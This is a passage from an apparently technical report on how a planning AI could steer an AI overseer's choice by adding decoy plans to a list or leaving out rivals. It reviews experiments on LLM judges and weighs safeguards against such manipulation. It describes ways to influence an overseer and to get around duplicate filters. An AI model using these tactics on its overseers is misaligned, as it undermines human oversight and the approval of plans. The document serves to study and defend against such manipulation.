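| C (decoy) | 3 hours | 1% |

Plan C is slower than A and just as risky, but it is faster than B, so A dominates it and B does not. The argument that C could mislead the overseer goes as follows:

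1. The planner writes the list, and the overseer chooses from it.
2. Every description on the list is true.
3. The overseer almost never picks C, but its odds of picking A over B are higher when C is on the list.
4. The planner can therefore influence the choice between A and B by adding C, without making a false statement.

Anyone who checks the plans one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the effect comes from presenting them together. The planner can also cause it unintentionally, for example by listing every variation it considered, including C, a slower version of A.

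Only the claim about the odds needs evidence. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* supports the general point that the odds between two options depend on the rest of the list. The hiring experiment by Valkanova and Yordanov supports the more specific point that a dominated option helps the one that dominates it. But that experiment used two models from 2023, and years of experience are much easier to compare than plans written in prose.

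### The nearest tests

The closest test found so far is about commuting. In the 2025 paper *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, DeepSeek-V3.1 played a commuter choosing between a free road and a faster toll road. The experimenters then added a second toll road that was slower and more expensive than the first. Each day the model named the roads it wanted to use more often, and a fixed rule raised their shares by an amount that shrank over time.

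| Version | Roads available | Free road | First toll road | Added toll road | Log-odds shift toward the first toll road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | two | 31% | 69% | – | – |
| Standard | three | 24% | 74% | 2% | +0.33 |
| Faster free road | two | 45% | 55% | – | – |
| Faster free road | three | 32% | 66% | 1% | +0.52 |

The first toll road's own share rose in both versions, which violates regularity. It rose even though extra traffic slowed that road down. A conventional traffic model, fitted to the two-road shares, predicted no change. The language model's written reasoning often began by comparing the two toll roads, found one better on both time and price, and then treated that as a reason to use it more. Reasoning did not prevent the effect here and may have produced it.

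Several features of the experiment weaken it as evidence about overseers. The prompt asked for human-like reasoning with limited rationality, so the model may have been imitating people. The shares come from many small daily adjustments, not independent choices, and are averaged over only the six of ten runs closest to the mean. The model was also choosing a road for itself, not reviewing another system's proposals.

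Agents that use a computer often choose from lists, for example when they decide which item on the screen to click. Huang and colleagues changed only how one such agent picked from each list, using a method called Runoff that shortlists options before comparing them. The number of tasks the agent completed, out of 316, rose from 21 to 27 with one Qwen model and from 9 to 14 with a smaller one. These gains are small, and the experiment did not include a decoy, but the results suggest that how an agent chooses from lists can affect whether it finishes a task.

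In some agent benchmarks, "decoy" means something else. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a decoy is a wrong option with a tempting feature, such as the lowest price, and is designed so that an agent that doesn't know the user's rule will pick it. Such a test measures how often the agent picks the wrong option, not whether that option changes the choice between two others.

Applying decoy results to AI overseers is therefore an extrapolation.

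### How much a shift would matter

If the target starts with probability p and the decoy shifts the log-odds by s nats in its favour, the new probability is:

p′ = p × exp(s) / [p × exp(s) + 1 − p]

| Target's chance without the decoy | After a shift of 0.3 nats | After a shift of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 23% |
| 50% | 57% | 73% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

These two shifts are realistic sizes for at least one model. In Jev, one added option typically moved the odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, and padding a list to 255 options moved them by about 1 nat. But those figures measure only the size of a shift, while the table treats every shift as favouring the target. The table also leaves out the few choices that go to the decoy.

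The top row matters most if the target is a harmful plan that the overseer usually rejects. Out of 1,000 such choices, the overseer would approve the harmful plan about 100 times without a decoy, 130 times after a shift of 0.3 nats and 232 times after a shift of 1 nat.

If the overseer always picks its top option, a shift of 0.3 nats can reverse the choice only if the competitor leads by no more than 57% to 43%, and a shift of 1 nat only if it leads by no more than 73% to 27%.

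### Overseers that never see a list

Padding a list of plans cannot affect an overseer that sees only one plan at a time. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent built this way. One prompt generates a small set of alternative actions, and a separate predictor evaluates only the action it receives, without proposing or selecting actions itself. Padding also cannot affect an overseer that is shown only two plans to compare.

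This objection limits the argument to overseers that read several options together.

A decoy could also reach a pointwise overseer through the text of a plan. Engineers often describe the alternatives they rejected, and a planner trained on their documents may do the same. An overseer scoring only plan A would then still read about plan C. Nobody seems to have tested this. However, Sun and colleagues found that unanswered shopping problems about other products could change a model's next choice, so material outside the list can matter.

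### Near-ties that are not ties

A decoy mostly affects choices between plans that the overseer rates about equally. If two plans really are about equally good, little is lost when the overseer picks one over the other. But an overseer may rate them equally because it can't tell which is better, and then picking the wrong one could matter.

In the Jev experiment, every contested pair (one where both labels had some real chance) contained one right and one wrong label. Adding one option that was not a paraphrase changed 14% to 16% of Jev's answers on the contested banking messages. Overall accuracy hardly moved, so about as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Unplanned padding may therefore do little harm on average, but a planner that could predict which way each answer would change could do more harm.

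More comparisons are near-ties for a weaker judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, gave more circular preferences when the models it was comparing were closer in performance. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave many circular preferences regardless of the size of the gap. The paper hypothesizes that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not detect the differences in quality.

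Newer judges have the same difficulty when all the answers come from one system. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

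| Judge | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts, easy set | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |

A verdict is inconsistent if the judge's view of which answer is better changes when the order of the two answers is swapped. An overseer choosing among one planner's proposals faces a situation like the hard set, so close calls may be common.

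### When padding backfires

A planner that adds a decoy without knowing the overseer well could easily hurt its own target. In Jev, adding a label similar to the wrong answer hurt that answer, and He and Liu's decoys lowered the target's share in GPT-4o-mini. The effect can depend on the amount of padding. Adding two unrelated labels moved Jev's odds slightly toward the right answer, by 0.06 nats on average. Adding 14 moved them slightly away from it, by 0.04 nats, and adding 253 moved them away by 0.31. But in Laya, Khan and colleagues found that longer lists helped the right answer against a fixed rival.

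A decoy that is too good competes with the option it is meant to promote. In a third version of the traffic experiment, the first toll road had less capacity, so heavy traffic made it slower than the added road. The added road then took 49% of the traffic and the first toll road 48%.

This makes padding unreliable for a planner that has to guess its effect. That is less of a problem for a planner that can test several versions of a list on the overseer, or on a copy of it, and keep whichever works. The unpredictability is also a problem for the overseer's owner, because a choice that shifts unpredictably with irrelevant items is a poor basis for approving a plan.

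### Accidental and deliberate decoys

Most decoys in ordinary use are probably accidental. A search tool may return several outdated versions of one document, or a planner may describe the same plan twice in different words. A slightly worse version of plan A may help A, as the dominated candidates did in the hiring experiment, but a reworded copy of A may split A's share, as the paraphrase of the wrong answer did in Jev.

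Better instructions to the planner could prevent some accidental padding. The prompt in *EvoBelief* asks for distinct kinds of action rather than paraphrases of one choice. It is meant to cover more possibilities, but it should also reduce near-copies. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* similarly recommends removing near-duplicates and never padding a list with options from another subject.

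Deliberate decoys are harder to deal with than accidental ones because whoever adds them can adapt. A filter that deletes plans with nearly identical wording will catch most accidental copies, but a planner can get around it by rewording a copy or changing a minor detail. Safeguards against deliberate padding should therefore be judged by what they guarantee in the worst case, while average performance is enough for accidental copies.

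A planner that wants a particular result can also take the simpler route of leaving out the best rival plan. Omission works even if the overseer's choices perfectly satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the overseer cannot choose a plan that isn't on the list. Padding matters more when someone checks that the list includes all the serious plans, because a padded list can pass that check.

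### Would training reward padding?

Training might teach a planner to pad its lists without anyone intending it. Suppose a planner recommends one plan in each list and receives a reward whenever the overseer picks that plan. If the overseer picks it more often from lists that include a certain kind of weak alternative, training will make such lists more common. This is a conjecture that no experiment covered here tests. The same reward would also favour leaving out good rivals, so a padded list would not by itself prove that a decoy effect caused the padding.

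The risk of padding depends heavily on how the reward is assigned. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, trained small Qwen models for role-play using a judge's comparisons. Their method pairs up a model's answers, has the judge compare each pair in both orders, and discards the pair if the verdicts disagree. It then rewards or penalises each answer for its own result, so a weak answer gains nothing by making another look better. The judge never sees more than two answers at once, and long winning answers earn a smaller reward than short ones. Cao and colleagues did not test padding, but their design creates little incentive for it. The risk is greater when a single reward covers a whole list.

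An irrelevant option can also affect training through the data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a simulation with artificial preferences. When the data contained only the options R and B, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produced a model that almost always chose B, the majority's favourite. When the data also contained a third option, G, the trained model almost always chose R. This is probably because RLHF usually gives each option one score based on all its comparisons, so R's wins against G raised its score. A model trained with a different target, based on a voting rule called maximal lotteries, chose B in both cases. The simulation tested how training combines preferences and did not involve a judge reading a list.

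### Comparing the safeguards

The last column of this table counts the option descriptions the overseer has to read to choose from a list of 20, which is a rough measure of the work involved.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Descriptions read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about decoys | Nothing | The whole problem | 20 |
| Averaging over 20 rotations of the list | Every option takes every position once | Decoys, and some effects of order | 400 |
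| Removing dominated options | No option stays that is dominated on the recorded attributes | Attributes nobody recorded, and decoys that nothing dominates | 20 or fewer |
| Scoring each option separately | No score depends on the other options | Errors that a comparison would catch | 20 |
| Writing the criteria first | The options cannot influence the criteria | How the overseer applies them | 20 |
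| Rerunning with each option left out in turn | Any single option that changes the result will show up, apart from noise | Which result is right | 400 |

Warning an AI overseer about decoys takes almost no effort, but the warning that Valkanova and Yordanov tested did not reliably help. Nobody has shown that warnings work better on models that reason before answering.

### Orders and shortlists

Averaging over orders can reduce position bias, but it can't remove a true decoy effect, because the decoy is present in every order. Rotations also leave some influence of order, since they cover only 20 of the possible arrangements of 20 options. Across two open models and five datasets, Huang and colleagues found that shuffling changed 18.6% of answers from a single list and 9.3% of answers averaged over rotations. In Laya, averaging over ten orders raised accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points,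 and Khan and colleagues could not rule out that the true gain was zero.

Runoff takes less compute than averaging over rotations when the list is long. It scores each option separately, keeps the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the probability (but always at least three), and then compares only those in every rotation. If four options remain from a list of 20, the model processes 20 + 4² = 36 descriptions instead of 20² = 400. On one set of banking questions, runoff took Qwen3-8B 77 milliseconds, compared with 308 for averaging over rotations.

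With Runoff, shuffling changed no answers in either open model. On lists of 20 options, Runoff was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for rotations and 73.0% for a single list. It did worse on difficult exam questions, partly because the shortlist sometimes omits the correct answer. On those questions, Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with rotations.

A shortlist protects against clutter better than against a well-made decoy. Huang and colleagues found that rearranging options the model had nearly ruled out could change its answer, so removing those options makes sense. But Runoff always keeps at least three options, so it would keep plan C in the database example. On a longer list, C might still reach the shortlist because it is almost as good as A. Shortlisting also did not reliably improve accuracy when Khan and colleagues tried it on Laya.

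### Removing dominated options

If the plans come with recorded attributes, a program can delete plan C before the overseer sees the list. This takes little compute and targets the decoys that produce the attraction effect, but it doesn't prevent the compromise effect. Adding a plan that takes one hour and has a 5% risk would make A the middle option, and the program would keep the new plan because no other plan dominates it.

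Plans written in prose have no such table of attributes. A model would have to judge dominance itself, and comparing every pair of 20 plans takes 190 comparisons. It would also make mistakes, as GPT-5 sometimes did when Castleman and colleagues gave it CVs that differed by one qualification. Deleting plans can remove the best one if the record omits an important attribute. For example, Plan C might be the only plan the company can reverse halfway through. A log of the deleted plans would let someone check for such errors.

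### Scoring each option separately

Scoring each plan separately gives the strongest guarantee, because the overseer never sees a list that could influence it. The main drawback is lower accuracy, which fell by 8.7 percentage points in Jev. Separate scoring also has some benefit beyond decoys, since Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive rewrite changed far fewer pointwise verdicts than pairwise ones.

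Scoring options separately can also lead to a different decision from comparing them directly, and it is often unclear which decision is right. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) measured this discrepancy in dollars in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In one question, the models estimated the most the person would pay for a single item. In another, they estimated how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as a second offer.

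The answers to the two questions should agree. Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $520 for one that costs $380. The first would leave the person $100 better off and the second $140. When the model compares the two offers directly, it should therefore estimate that the second could cost $40 more before the person stopped preferring it. If it estimates instead that the second would have to be $10 cheaper to match the first, it has reversed its preference.

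| Model | Comparisons with a significant disagreement | Comparisons with a reversed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Each model made 48 comparisons and answered every question 15 times, so random variation between answers is unlikely to explain most of the disagreements. Reversals were much rarer, between one and six per model. Ford and colleagues did not ask real people, so their results can't show which kind of question better reflects what someone wants. They also note that they did not test judges of written answers.

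Feng and colleagues compared scores with pairwise verdicts on written answers. The two agreed on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones for GPT-5-Chat, and on 69% and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ties probably explain part of the gap, because a judge often gives two similar answers the same score. Even so, switching from comparison to separate scoring would change many close decisions for reasons unrelated to decoys.

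### Writing the criteria first

An overseer that reads all the plans before deciding what matters could let them influence its criteria. For example, including plan C might make speed seem more important only because A is faster than C. Writing the criteria before reading the plans prevents this.

Feng and colleagues argue that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking fell by 11.0%.

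The rubric clearly helped, but these measures are weak evidence of shifting criteria. The first compares verdicts on the same two answers in opposite orders, so a change cannot come from the judge seeing different answers. The second mostly counts the same problem again, because each pair with inconsistent verdicts requires at least one change. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.75 such pairs per question (25% of 15) and 4.08 changes in total, which leaves very few changes that could come from contradictions between different pairs. The rubric may have worked mainly by making the judge less sensitive to order or by reducing random variation.

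A rubric requires one extra call per question, and the overseer can combine it with any other safeguard. It doesn't guarantee that the overseer will apply the criteria consistently across lists, and nobody appears to have tested whether a rubric weakens a decoy effect. Using a panel of different models as judges can also improve consistency. In Feng and colleagues' tests, panels reduced inconsistency by 2% to 15% compared with their best member, while debates between copies of one model usually increased it. A panel would not help much if all its members reacted to a decoy in the same way.

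### Rerunning the choice

The most direct check is to remove a losing plan and have the overseer choose again. If the overseer picks plan A from the full list but plan B when plan C is missing, C may have changed the result. Running the full list a second time shows whether the difference could be noise.

Leaving out each of 20 options in turn takes 20 extra runs. This is affordable for a decision model, since the Jev researchers paid $6.79 for 284,463 calls. The runs would take much longer with an overseer that reasons for several minutes before answering. Removing one option at a time can also miss a group of decoys, because the rest of the group stays on the list. Averaging the results over random subsets of options might fix that. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* proposes this but does not test it.

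A version that takes less compute compares only the two leading plans, in both orders. In Laya, predictions built from pairwise comparisons came within 4.7 percentage points of the accuracy on full lists. But the predicted probabilities were off by 9 to 23 points, so a threshold chosen for full lists would not work for pairwise comparisons. A person could decide when the two-plan comparison and the full list give different results, though people find these cases hard too. When Feng and colleagues had different people judge the same hard pair in opposite orders, their verdicts were inconsistent 33% of the time.

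An overseer could also avoid comparing the full list by scoring each plan separately and then comparing only the top two. If its answers don't vary between identical runs, removing any plan outside the top two can't change the result, because the scores and the final comparison stay the same. A close copy of A could still change the result by taking second place. Suppose A scores 8.0 and B scores 7.8, but the overseer would prefer B in a direct comparison. A copy of A that scores 7.9 keeps B out of the final comparison, and A wins. Removing near-duplicates before the final comparison would prevent this if the overseer can recognise them.
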